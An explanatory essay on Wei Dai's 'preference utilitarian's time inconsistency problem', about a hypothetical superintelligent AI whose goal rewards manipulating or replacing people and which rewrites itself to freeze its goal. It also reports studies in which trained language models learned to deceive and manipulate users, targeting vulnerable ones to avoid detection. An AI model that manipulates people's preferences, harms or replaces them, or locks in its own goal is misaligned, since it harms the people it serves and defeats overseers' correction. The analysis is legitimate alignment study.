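# Wei Dai's preference utilitarian's time inconsistency problem

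## The 2010 post and the ideas it uses

The preference utilitarian's time inconsistency problem is a puzzle about how to define exactly the goal of satisfying everyone's preferences when the agent pursuing it can also change who exists and what they want. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2010) posed it in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, published on 15 January on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The agent in the post is a superintelligent AI, a machine far more capable than any human. If the AI counts everyone who will ever exist, it can better achieve its goal by replacing people or changing their minds. If it counts only the people alive when it decides, its goal changes as people are born and die, so it has reason to fix the goal permanently at one moment. The post is barely a page long and takes several ideas from ethics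 and decision theory for granted.

### Preferences and what satisfies them

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best total result for everyone it affects, but they disagree about what to total. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham add up happiness, the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Preference utilitarians add up how well the act satisfies the preferences of everyone affected.

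On the standard account, which Heathwood gives in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a desire is satisfied if the thing desired actually occurs, whether or not the person learns of it or feels anything. The word "satisfaction" can therefore mislead, because it sounds like a feeling. For example, a woman may want her estranged brother to be alive and well. If he is, her preference is satisfied, even if someone has told her that he is dead and she is grieving. If he is dead and a friend lies to her that he is well, she feels better but her preference is not satisfied. If only her welfare is counted, a utilitarian about happiness has to rank the second case higher, while a preference utilitarian has to rank the first higher.

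Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a person's preference that p as satisfied if and only if p. Satisfaction is then a match between what someone wants and how things are, and one can produce it by changing either. If Ann has a banana and would rather have an apple, one can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. Zinke points out that preference utilitarianism, as usually stated, is neutral between these options, though its readers normally have only the first in mind.

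The view became prominent in the twentieth century, and Heathwood thinks its hold was strongest among economists. A. C. Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he wanted something measurable, and money could measure those states only through people's desires. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept the desires. The word "utility" changed similarly in decision theory. It was at first neutral about what is good for people, then came to mean a measure of what they want. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer were among the philosophers who adopted the view. This history explains why Wei Dai can move from "preferences" to "utilities" without comment.

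Adding up different people's preferences requires a common scale. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, gives the example of a teacher who has agreed to meet two students, who are already waiting. The weather is beautiful and the teacher wants to cycle there instead of driving, with strength +4. The students want the teacher there soon, so they oppose the cycling with strengths −3 and −2. The sum is −1, so the teacher should drive, even though the teacher's preference is the strongest of the three. This conclusion assumes that the students' preferences are measured in the same units as the teacher's. Rabinowicz calls that assumption "highly contentious" but grants it for the sake of argument. Wei Dai's formulas need it too. In the comments under the post, a user called timtyler remarked that the usual definitions don't explain how anyone could measure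 satisfaction so that it adds up over several people.

If the number of people can vary, the ranking of outcomes can also depend on where each person's scale has its zero. In a fixed group, adding 10 to one person's figure for every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged. But suppose one possible future has 10 people at 5 each, and another has 30 people at 2 each. The totals are 50 and 60. Lowering everyone's scale by one point changes them to 40 and 30, which reverses the ranking. An AI that compares futures with different populations therefore needs a meaningful zero, which the post does not supply, as well as a common unit.

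### Goals that last and goals that shift

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as possible. An agent unsure of what its actions will lead to maximises *expected* utility, weighting each outcome's number by that outcome's probability. In Wei Dai's post, the outcomes are world-histories, complete courses of events, past and future, that the AI could bring about. Wei Dai took a similar approach the year before in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which treats a universe as a program and represents preferences as a utility function over the program's execution history. Whole histories are suitable outcomes because people care about more than the present. Someone may want an old promise to have been kept, or a forest to outlast her, and the state of the world on any one day isn't enough to settle whether she gets what she wants.

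An agent is time-inconsistent if its later self will rank the same options differently, so that it cannot rely on that self to carry out its plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a person who plans to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence. The preference changes because a reward becomes more attractive as it gets closer, and the indulgence is available immediately. A saver who expects this might set up an automatic transfer on payday so that the later self does not get to choose.

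A machine that can rewrite its own program can take the more drastic precaution of replacing its goal. An agent is reflectively consistent if its current goal gives it no reason to do so. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would ordinarily refuse an offer to change that goal to making staples, since it would then make fewer paperclips. A time-inconsistent machine will often accept such an offer, because it expects its present goal to be a poor guide to what it will do later.

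### From U to U′ to U″

The post starts from someone else's question. In May 2007 a user named DanielLC, writing on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, took preference utilitarianism to be about making preferences and the universe coincide, and asked whether it would not be "much easier to change peoples’ preferences than the universe". (The original forum closed at around that time and the entry dropped out of sight. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *felicifia a utilitarianism forum* later found an archived copy.)

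Wei Dai turns the question into a fault in a formula. Suppose that programmers give a superintelligent AI this goal:

U(w) = Σ uᵢ(w), summed over every person i who exists at any time in world-history w.

Here uᵢ(w) is the number that person i's utility function assigns to w, and a "person" is any morally relevant agent. U is the sum of these numbers over everyone who ever exists in the history w. Who exists depends on which history the AI chooses, so the AI partly determines whose utilities are counted. It might kill everyone now alive and create new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy. Or it might use its intelligence to persuade existing people to be more satisfied with the universe as it is.

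DanielLC's question, as Wei Dai quotes it, concerns only changing preferences. Wei Dai added the AI and the replacement of one population by another. People who are killed stay on the list because they existed in w. Their thwarted preferences still count against the plan, so it is an improvement only if the newcomers' utilities outweigh them.

Wei Dai's repair takes the list out of the AI's hands:

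U′(w) = Σ uᵢ(w), summed over every person i who exists at the time of decision.

With this change, people the AI might create later add nothing to the score, so it gains nothing by creating people whose preferences are easy to satisfy. Wei Dai takes this to solve DanielLC's problem but points out that it makes the AI's goal change over time. "The time of decision" is a different moment for each decision, and the goal changes as people are born and die in between.

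Suppose that the people alive today want a certain valley to stay wild, and that the AI foresees a population a century from now that will want to build on it. By its present ranking, the best histories are ones in which nobody builds. It can also predict that its later self, scoring by the wishes of the people then alive, will approve the building. It is in the position of the saver who knows what will happen on payday, except that it can edit its own goal. So it adopts:

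U″(w) = Σ uᵢ(w), summed over every person i who existed at T0.

T0 is a constant, the moment at which the AI rewrites itself. At T0 the two goals rank every history the same way, and U″ keeps each later decision consistent with that ranking. Wei Dai concludes that an AI capable of reflection and self-modification should notice this immediately and make the change. The time inconsistency and the reason it gives the AI to rewrite itself are Wei Dai's own contribution and do not appear in DanielLC's question.

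The resulting AI is reflectively consistent, but Wei Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want it. It lets the people alive at T0, an arbitrary moment, decide everything that comes afterwards, so anyone born later matters only to the extent that those people care about them. Wei Dai thinks an approach by the economist Robin Hanson, which tries to include the preferences of past, future and merely possible people, may work, but adds that Hanson does not seem to have worked out the details or written them down. Wei Dai ends by asking readers whether the AI should sum over every logically possible utility function with equal weight and, if not, what weights it should use.

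The first to object, a user called wedrifid, replied that U″ *was* the right outcome and that utilitarianism as typically described is close to silly. Wei Dai answered that the post was mostly addressed to utilitarians, and claimed not to be one but to have some intellectual sympathy for the view and want to see its most coherent versions. The argument is best read as a test of whether one family of goals is coherent. Someone who never set out to weigh everybody's preferences, including those of the unborn, can accept U″ without difficulty, as wedrifid did.

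### When to read a preference

The formulas specify whose preferences count, but uᵢ(w) doesn't specify which time's preferences to use when people change their minds. This gap matters most for the claim that U′ solves DanielLC's problem, because someone whom the AI has persuaded to want less was alive at the time of decision and so counts in U′ just as in U.

Imagine a town with a single resident, who wants a library. The AI can build a modest one, or it can talk her out of wanting one. Her score for each history may depend on when one consults her:

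| World-history | By her preferences at the time of decision | By her preferences at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI builds a modest library | 8 | 8 |
| The AI persuades her that the town is fine without one | 2 | 10 |

If the sum uses her preferences at the time of decision, the AI builds the library. If it uses her preferences at the end, the AI tries to persuade her, under U′ just as under U. Either way, U′ removes the reward for creating easily pleased newcomers, but it blocks persuasion only if the sum uses her preferences at the time of decision.

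U has the same gap. Heathwood describes two ways to judge a whole life by the desires in it. One is to add up each satisfaction and subtract each frustration as they occur. The other is to ask which life the person most wants to lead. The two can give different answers, since a person may prefer a life with less satisfaction in it. Wei Dai's uᵢ(w) looks more like the second, since it is a single number from each person for an entire history. But what a person most wants may change between twenty and sixty, so the second method also has to specify the date of the preference it uses.

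Wei Dai probably meant U′ to use preferences as they stand when the AI decides, because otherwise the repair would not solve the problem that prompted it. This reading has consequences that the post leaves out. Wei Dai names births and deaths as the cause of the shifting goal, but on this reading the goal also shifts whenever a living person's preferences change, so an AI serving a population with no births or deaths could still be time-inconsistent. A commenter, LauraABJ, thought such changes within one person were a far worse problem than differences between generations, and gave the example of a heroin addict, who during the addiction really does prefer heroin to a normal life. U″ has to fix both the list of people and what they wanted at T0, and the AI will go on serving those wishes long after the people have dropped them.

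Stuart Armstrong, a researcher commenting on *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, tried to avoid that rigidity by having the AI consult current preferences at every step. It would decide whether to industrialise a tribe based on what the tribe wants now, and if it went ahead, it would base later decisions on what the industrialised people want. The AI would then gain nothing, when it made the choice, from changing people's minds, but their new wishes would still count once they had them. Armstrong soon conceded that the idea did not work in the simple form he had hoped for. Another commenter, Justin Shovelain, had asked what would keep such an AI from immediately rewriting itself to care only about the preferences people have now, which is the same pressure that turns U′ into U″.

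## Why counting everyone's satisfaction rewards changing what people want

Suppose the world contains two people, Ann and Ben, and the AI scores each person from 0 to 10 for how well a whole history of the world satisfies that person's preferences. It has three plans. Under "Serve", it improves the world and gets Ann and Ben to 6 each. Under "Persuade", it leaves the world alone and talks them into wanting what they already have. They score 10 each by their new preferences, but only 1 each by their original ones. Under "Replace", it kills them both, so they score 0 each, and creates 100 people who want the world exactly as it is and score 10 each.

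| Plan | U, using the preferences people end up with | Ann's and Ben's preferences at the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serve | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Persuade | 10 + 10 = 20 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Replace | 0 + 0 + (100 × 10) = 1000 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Replace scores highest on U, the sum over everyone who ever exists, and Serve scores lowest. Ann and Ben would choose the reverse order. Replace beats Persuade only because it involves more people, and with just two newcomers the two would tie. Persuade beats Serve because the AI gets to choose the preferences that determine its score.

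### Two readings of preference satisfaction

Whether Persuade achieves anything depends on what a preference utilitarian thinks is valuable. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) debate two answers in *Value Based on Preferences*. Österberg defends the satisfaction reading, on which what is valuable is that someone's preference is met. Rabinowicz defends the object reading, on which the thing the person wants is valuable. If Ann wants a rain forest to survive, the value lies in the match between her wish and the forest's survival on the first reading, and in the survival itself on the second.

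Suppose loggers are going to fell the forest. On the satisfaction reading, the AI can still do some good by getting Ann to want timber instead, because her preference would then match what happens. On Rabinowicz's reading, changing her preference does no good, because the forest is still gone. Rabinowicz holds that the forest's survival would be valuable even if nobody cared about it, provided that we, with our actual preferences, want it to survive in that case too. McNaughton and Garrard (1996), reviewing the debate, compare this with defining "green" by the colour responses that humans actually have. On that definition, leaves would stay green even if human eyes changed.

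Holding the preferences fixed removes the reward for persuasion. Van Roojen (1996), another reviewer, points out that one could accept an object reading without holding them fixed, and let what is valuable depend on what the people in each possible situation would want. An AI that made Ann want timber might then make timber valuable, so persuasion would be rewarded again. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, similarly grants that the two readings may agree completely about how well off each person is.

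Critics mainly complain that Rabinowicz's version isn't utilitarian. Utilitarians care how well lives go, whereas on this view our preferences determine which things are valuable, and those things are valuable whether or not anyone benefits. McNaughton and Garrard observe that if people preferred a world with no sentient beings, such a world would count as valuable. Van Roojen adds that, on this view, our wishes about a situation outrank the wishes of the people who would be living in it. Van Weelden, however, thinks the object reading is truer to how desire works. A keen dancer is drawn to a party by the dancing, not by the compound fact that he wants to dance and does.

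If the AI holds Ann's preferences fixed, it will disregard her change of mind even when she comes to it on her own. That is a practical problem for someone building an AI, even if they don't care whether the goal deserves the name "utilitarian".

### Desires created in order to satisfy them

Parfit (1984) gives the best-known example of a satisfied desire that seems worthless in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once from an ample supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, and the rest of your day is unchanged. You would rather not become an addict, and you will always regret becoming one, but these feelings are much weaker than the morning desire.

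A theory that adds up fulfilled desires and subtracts unfulfilled ones, each weighted by its strength, implies that the injection benefits you. If the morning desire has strength 9 and the day's regret has strength 2, you gain 7 a day for life. Parfit finds this implausible. Ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have would avoid this result, but it would also imply that great pain isn't bad for someone who would prefer not to have their intense desire to be out of it. Parfit prefers to count only "global" preferences, which are about one's life, or a part of it, considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is against addiction both before and after the injection.

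That deals with the drug because the drug doesn't change its victim's view of life as a whole. A superintelligent persuader could change that view too. After Persuade, Ann is entirely glad of the life she has. Parfit also says that we should consult the preferences a person would have in each available alternative, and that the best alternative is the one that fulfils the strongest of them. By that standard, Persuade seems best for Ann.

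Zinke takes the idea to its limit with a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences, then installs the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the person comes to want intensely that it died on a Tuesday. Once everyone is connected to the machine, total satisfaction reaches its maximum for the existing population, and nothing outside their heads has changed. Zinke notes that the machine could raise the total further by creating new people to have preferences, which is the same step that takes the AI from Persuade to Replace.

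The pointlessness of the new desires may not be the only reason these cases seem bad. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that gives people new desires that aren't pointless. It would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but raise their lifetime satisfaction. The essay suggests that someone who prefers to honour their present attachments could be worse off for taking it.

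### Cases where changing a preference seems right

But a ban on changing preferences would go too far. Zinke imagines a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't fix. Her parents can't satisfy the preference, so it seems right for them to interest her in painting or sport. In another case, a couple can afford only one honeymoon and are determined to take it together, but one wants to go to the sea and the other to the mountains. A friend who wants both of them to get their wish has to change what at least one of them wants.

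Zinke therefore considers a rule that the AI should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. This fits the intuitions fairly well. But if 6 is the most that Serve can achieve, the rule seems to let the AI talk Ann and Ben out of wanting whatever they still lack. Zinke's own worry is that preference utilitarianism gives no reason to adopt the rule. The natural justification is respect for people's autonomy, but a theory that values only satisfied preferences gives no obvious reason to respect it.

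The philosopher Dale Dorsey looks for a reason in self-interest instead, in work that includes *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* and the book *A Theory of Prudence*. In Dorsey's example, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one set of tests left. She could take the tests, or take a pill that would make her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. On this view, a fact can't count in favour of an act if it becomes a reason only because someone performs that act.

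Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, replies with a case where the preference changes for a more ordinary reason. Suppose Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about it for longer. Dorsey's principle implies that thinking for longer would be a mistake, which is hard to believe. Heathwood also describes Steven, a depressed man who will spend the rest of his life in cold Fargo, North Dakota, and who doesn't currently care about the weather. Two drugs would each cure him completely, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. He should clearly take the one that makes him prefer cold weather, even though its only advantage comes from a preference the drug creates.

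Steven's case is a good reason not to disregard every preference that an action creates. It is weaker support for Persuade, because the AI would remove a preference Ann already has, whereas Steven has no existing preference about the weather to lose. Heathwood is also asking what is in a person's own interest, and the answer doesn't settle what someone else may do to that person. Neither difference affects U, because its only input from Ann is her score.

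### Counting only frustration

Another response is to stop counting satisfied preferences as a benefit. The political philosopher Brian Barry's slogan was that we should favour "making desires satisfied" but be neutral about "making satisfied desires". Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, develops a similar idea into antifrustrationism, the theory that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as having no preference. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, quotes Fehige's example, in which someone paints a tree beside the Sydney Opera House red and Kate takes a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Fehige doubts that this does her any good. The pill gives her a new preference, and the paint only keeps that preference from being frustrated.

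Applied to Ann and Ben, this means the AI adds up how far each person falls short of 10 and minimizes the total. Serve leaves a shortfall of 4 + 4 = 8. Replace leaves 10 + 10 = 20 for Ann and Ben, and the 100 contented newcomers don't reduce that total, so the AI no longer gains by replacing them. But Persuade leaves a shortfall of 0, which now makes it the best plan.

That 0 assumes that a preference stops counting once its holder loses it. If Ann's and Ben's old preferences still counted, Persuade would leave 9 + 9 = 18 units of frustration and Serve would win. Counting only frustration still doesn't answer the question of timing.

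The theory has its own drawback, which Dietz calls radical pessimism. It implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having been born, and that a life with any unsatisfied desire is worse. An AI that followed the theory could be dangerous. Suppose that under Serve, Ann and Ben have seven descendants who each reach 8 out of 10. The total shortfall is then 22, with 8 from Ann and Ben and 14 from their descendants. Killing Ann and Ben and creating nobody would leave a shortfall of 20, so the theory ranks that outcome higher.

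Dietz also considers excluding desires that arise in the wrong way, such as through hypnosis. But if someone has already hypnotised a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, giving her the book does seem to benefit her. The exclusion also leaves an incentive to create satisfied desires by other, acceptable methods. An AI barred from hypnosis could try to change people's desires through honest conversation, and would presumably be very good at it.

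### Objections from the comments

Several commenters on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* thought that persuasion was either impossible under the AI's goal or not so bad. Kutta argued that an AI can't satisfy people by adjusting their preferences if they prefer not to have them adjusted. This is right by the preferences Ann has at the time of the decision, and her objection may be part of why she gives Persuade only 1.

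Zinke answers this kind of objection by changing the highest-order preference first and working down. Ann's wish that nobody interfere with her wish about the forest is changed before the wish about the forest itself, so each preference is gone before anyone acts against it. The exception is a preference that refers to itself, such as the wish that nobody interfere with any of one's preferences, including this one. Changing that preference does violate it, but Zinke points out that enough satisfaction elsewhere could outweigh the loss. Kutta's objection therefore protects Ann only if the AI must keep counting preferences it has removed.

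Hal Finney was less troubled by the prospect. He wrote that there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade human beings, so the result wouldn't be a disaster. He also noted a long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as one finds it. Bricker (2014) gives contentment a similar role in *Prudence*, arguing that a prudent person acts to get what he wants and also, whenever possible, makes himself want what he gets.

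Wei Dai answered that if persuasion has limits, the AI would modify people physically. Wei Dai also told a story in which the AI finds itself too unintelligent to persuade us and builds a more powerful AI to advise it. The second AI alters the first so that it is perfectly satisfied with things as they are. With that goal met, both shut down and leave humanity unchanged. The story works only if the second AI treats the first as someone to satisfy, which U wouldn't require unless the first counted as a morally relevant agent. The point about physical modification doesn't depend on this assumption and is the stronger reply to Finney.

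John_Maxwell, another commenter, would have found contentment "pretty satisfactory", reasoning that life today is unimaginably better than a medieval peasant's and yet ecstatic happiness is still rare. Nick Tarleton replied that preferences and emotions are "entirely distinct (in principle)". Tarleton would probably accept being made happier but did not want his "real" preferences to change. Much of the appeal of Finney's suggestion may come from treating preferences and emotions as the same thing. Ann could become calmer and still want the forest to survive, but Persuade requires her to stop wanting it.

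LauraABJ's heroin example shows that a person's approval after their preferences have changed offers little protection. A friend who had been an addict remembered failing out of school and slowly wasting away, and realising at the time that none of it mattered as long as there was heroin. LauraABJ expected many people to drift towards something similar once technology made preferences easy to alter. Mattnewport disagreed, because people buy far more books on dieting and managing money than on being happily fat or poor, which suggests they would use the technology to resist temptation. Mattnewport still found the idea of an AI making the change disturbing, so the two disagreed mostly about how people would change their own preferences.

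### Evidence from chatbots and recommender systems

Wei Dai's AI is hypothetical, but companies already adjust chatbots and recommender systems based on how users react. Experiments on these systems measure several different things. A chatbot that flatters Ann into pressing the thumbs-up button has won her approval, but this counts as Persuade only if what she wants has changed. She may want the same things as before and misjudge how well the chatbot served her.

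The early evidence on training concerns approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was feedback from simulated users in settings modelled on practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, which made the manipulation harder to detect. This is good evidence that models can learn through training to target the people whose scores are easiest to raise. It doesn't show that any person's preferences changed, since the users were simulated and the reward was their feedback.

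Developers have met a milder form of the problem with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. The predictions correlated well with the developers' main measure of quality, but the developers judged the predictions unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, and skipped it after a useful clarifying question. A model trained on this signal would learn to be wordy and ingratiating. The developers used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

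*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports other experiments, on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, which tracked changes in what participants believed and did when their decisions had real-world stakes. People can change their behaviour in this way without changing their preferences. For example, a saver may buy a fund because a chatbot misled them about it, while still wanting the same comfortable retirement as before.

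*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a shift in preference. In two of its experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, so many didn't get the one they had chosen, and gave them five minutes to exchange messages. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made them more willing to choose one in future, whether or not they had originally wanted one.

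In a longer study that the researchers ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days, on personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

The shift is worth taking seriously because five minutes a day produced it, but it is less clear what kind of change it was. Before their conversations, participants in the shorter experiments had on average expected less emotional support from an AI than from a human. Some may have learned that the AI was better than they thought, while their underlying wish for good company stayed the same. The study measured the effects of using existing models, and it does not show whether training had rewarded those models for making people want more of them. That reward is the part of Wei Dai's scenario that would make the shift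 a strategy.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tracked users' "liking" and "wanting" separately over time, a distinction similar to Tarleton's between emotions and preferences. Its randomised trials varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users by adjusting the model's internal representations in small steps. Measuring both liking and wanting makes it possible to detect wanting without enjoyment, which is what Parfit's drug produces.

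A lasting change in how people use a recommender system can be hard to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users saw and clicked on, and the recommendation algorithm learned from those clicks and kept showing them a different mix of content after the campaign ended. The platform became more engaging, which was not the aim. The researchers attribute the lasting effect to the algorithm's adaptation and not to persuasion alone, and they suggest that such campaigns could help platforms discover preferences that users already have. The change in clicks may therefore partly reflect things some users would have liked all along.

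## Why counting only the living leads the AI to freeze its goal

Under U′, people count toward the total only once they are alive, but the AI can foresee that new people will be added. Suppose Ann and Ben are alive at T0, and Cara will be born before T1 whatever the AI does. At T1, the AI must choose between two ways of using the same land. Plan A suits Ann and Ben but gives Cara nothing she will want. Plan B shares the land among all three.

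| Plan | Ann | Ben | Cara | U′ at T0 | U′ at T1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

At T0 the AI counts only Ann and Ben, so it prefers A by 12 to 6. At T1 it also counts Cara and prefers B by 14 to 12, though nobody has changed their mind and the AI has learned nothing. Deaths can shift the totals too. If Ann died before T1, the totals would be 6 for A and 11 for B.

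At T0 the AI can predict that if it leaves its goal alone, its later self will choose B, which is worth 6 by its current goal, U′. If it replaces "the people alive at the time of decision" with "Ann and Ben", its later self will choose A, which is worth 12. The rewrite gains 6 by U′, so an AI maximizing U′ should replace it with the rewritten goal, U″. Counting all three people, though, the rewrite lowers the total from 14 to 12.

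### The same step in an agent that discounts the future

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that would rewrite itself for a similar reason. The agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days it has to wait. It knows on Monday that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent wants to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

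Economists usually avoid this reversal by assuming that each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that rationality doesn't require this, and that almost every other way of discounting makes an agent inconsistent.

Miller and Yampolskiy's agent can repair itself by adding the number of days since the rewrite to the divisor. On Tuesday, one day after a Monday rewrite, the 16 is then worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, as on Monday. T0 plays the same role in U″. They also explain why the agent can't simply accept that its later self will value the options differently. If it were content with the later choice, its present utility function would already favour that choice. Likewise, an AI that was content at T0 to end up with B would already have to give weight to Cara.

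They list several reasons why such an agent might not rewrite its goal, or might delay doing so. Its makers may have locked the goal, or it may have another way to bind its later self. A lock would do little to protect Cara, because at T0 the AI could still start plan A irreversibly, or prevent her birth so that its later self has only Ann and Ben to count. Either move secures 12 by its present goal, as long as Ann and Ben don't mind. Preventing her birth has no counterpart in the discounting example, and is an option here because U′ counts whoever is alive at the time.

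### Planners who weigh the living and the unborn

In the 1980s, economists found a related inconsistency in models of a government that plans for several generations. *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (Calvo and Obstfeld, 1988) reports that some ways of adding up welfare produce plans that the government will later want to abandon. An earlier working paper, *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes* (Calvo and Obstfeld, 1985), traces the inconsistency to treating the living and the unborn differently.

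Their planner counts unborn people as well as living ones. The apparently natural approach is to discount living people's welfare for delay from today, and unborn people's from their birth. Suppose each period of delay halves the weight. At T0 the planner gives half weight to what Ann will consume at T1, because she has to wait one period, and full weight to what Cara will consume then, because she will be newborn. At T1 neither has to wait, so both get full weight. Cara's weight relative to Ann's has halved, so the planner takes back some of what it had originally set aside for Cara.

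Calvo and Obstfeld remove the inconsistency by discounting each person's welfare back to their date of birth. They concede that this may look unnatural for people already alive, but it keeps Ann's weight relative to Cara's the same at every date.

Being born lowers Cara's relative weight with this planner, but under U′ it raises her weight from 0 to 1. Under both goals, her weight depends on when someone does the sum. Her weight is always 1 under U and always 0 under U″. Both of these are consistent, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer U″, which ignores her.

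Real governments are closer to U′ when they represent only living people. In *Intergenerational altruism with future bias*, Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders model a sequence of such governments, each choosing its policies independently. Preferences in the model reverse over time, which creates conflict between successive generations. They argue that this gives governments an incentive to commit their successors by creating and maintaining a pay-as-you-go pension system. A government can't rewrite its successors' goals, so it has to leave them an arrangement they will want to keep.

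### Whether only a badly programmed AI would make the change

Mitchell Porter, commenting on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, thought an AI would have to be "badly programmed" to replace U′ with U″. U′ changes with time, while U″ keeps its T0 form forever. Over time they assign different utilities to the same future, so an AI maximising one has no obvious reason to adopt the other. Porter added that the phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

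Porter is right that the goal is ambiguous, and whether the objection works depends on how one interprets it. The AI might apply its goal afresh at every decision, listing the people alive at that moment and choosing the history with the highest total for them. On this reading, the AI at T0 ignores how U′ will score histories at T1. It compares A and B by Ann's and Ben's numbers alone, and the argument for freezing holds. An anonymous reply to Porter interpreted the goal this way. An AI that tried to maximise its score over all time would be considering people who do not yet exist, which U′ seems to rule out.

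Alternatively, the goal might be a single total over time:

V(w) = Σ uᵢ(w), summed over every moment t and every person i alive at t.

If T0 and T1 are the only moments, A scores 12 + 12 = 24 and B scores 6 + 14 = 20. The AI prefers A at both moments because V is the same function at each. If all three people live through T4, B scores higher, with 6 + (4 × 14) = 62 against A's 12 + (4 × 12) = 60, and the AI already knows this at T0. In both cases the AI has no reason to rewrite its goal, so Porter's objection succeeds.

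Nobody in the thread takes the analysis further, but V rewards the AI for creating people who are easy to satisfy, which is the fault U′ was meant to remove. A hundred contented newcomers at 10 each would add 1,000 at T1 and another 1,000 at every later moment. If V also uses people's preferences as they stand at each moment, it rewards persuasion too. V could be worse than U in one respect. U's sum still includes people the AI kills, but V's excludes them from the moment they die, so killing badly frustrated people would raise V's total if the scale puts them below zero.

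So Porter's objection works only if we read U′ in a way that brings back DanielLC's problem. Wei Dai almost certainly meant the AI to re-read the list, since the post defines U′ by who exists "at the time of decision" and offers it as a solution to that problem.

The argument for freezing also assumes that the AI looks ahead. *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* distinguishes a local decision rule, which ignores future choices, from a global one, which selects a whole policy at once. An AI that applied U′ locally would ignore the coming conflict, so it would have no reason to rewrite itself, but it could waste a lot of effort switching between plans. Suppose plan B is already in place at T0 and every switch takes half a point each from Ann and Ben. The AI switches to A because that gives Ann and Ben a total of 11 instead of 6. At T1 Cara counts too, and the AI switches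 back because the total for all three is then 12 instead of 11. Ann and Ben end up with 2 each, when they would have had 3 each if the AI had done nothing. Cara gets 8 either way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same kind of loss for someone whose preferences run in a circle, who pays for a series of trades and ends up with the computer they started with. A global rule applied at T0 would avoid the second switch by choosing A permanently. In practice, the AI would act as if it had adopted U″, but without rewriting its goal.

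### Why Armstrong's fix doesn't stop the rewrite

Stuart Armstrong proposes that the AI consult people's current preferences at each step. This proposal is open to JustinShovelain's rebuttal because it restricts only how the AI treats changes in *people's* preferences, which are hardly affected when the AI rewrites its own goal. Committing permanently to what a tribe wants today scores very highly by the tribe's current preferences.

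Armstrong had also added a large penalty for deaths, but another commenter, arbimote, pointed out that the AI might freeze a dying person to save their life and then disregard them because a frozen person has no current preferences. Armstrong replied that an earlier version of the proposal, for an oracle machine used only once, had worked reasonably well. This fits the diagnosis of time inconsistency, because a machine that makes only one decision can't make a later one that conflicts with it.

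### Whether a frozen goal would be so bad

Several commenters on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* saw nothing wrong with U″. wedrifid pointed out that many people alive now have altruistic preferences, which could take future people into account. Kutta went further and argued that anything worth considering is already something living people care about, including their future selves, later generations and animals. Adding anything else, in Kutta's view, would be as arbitrary as adopting the goal of a random paperclip-making AI.

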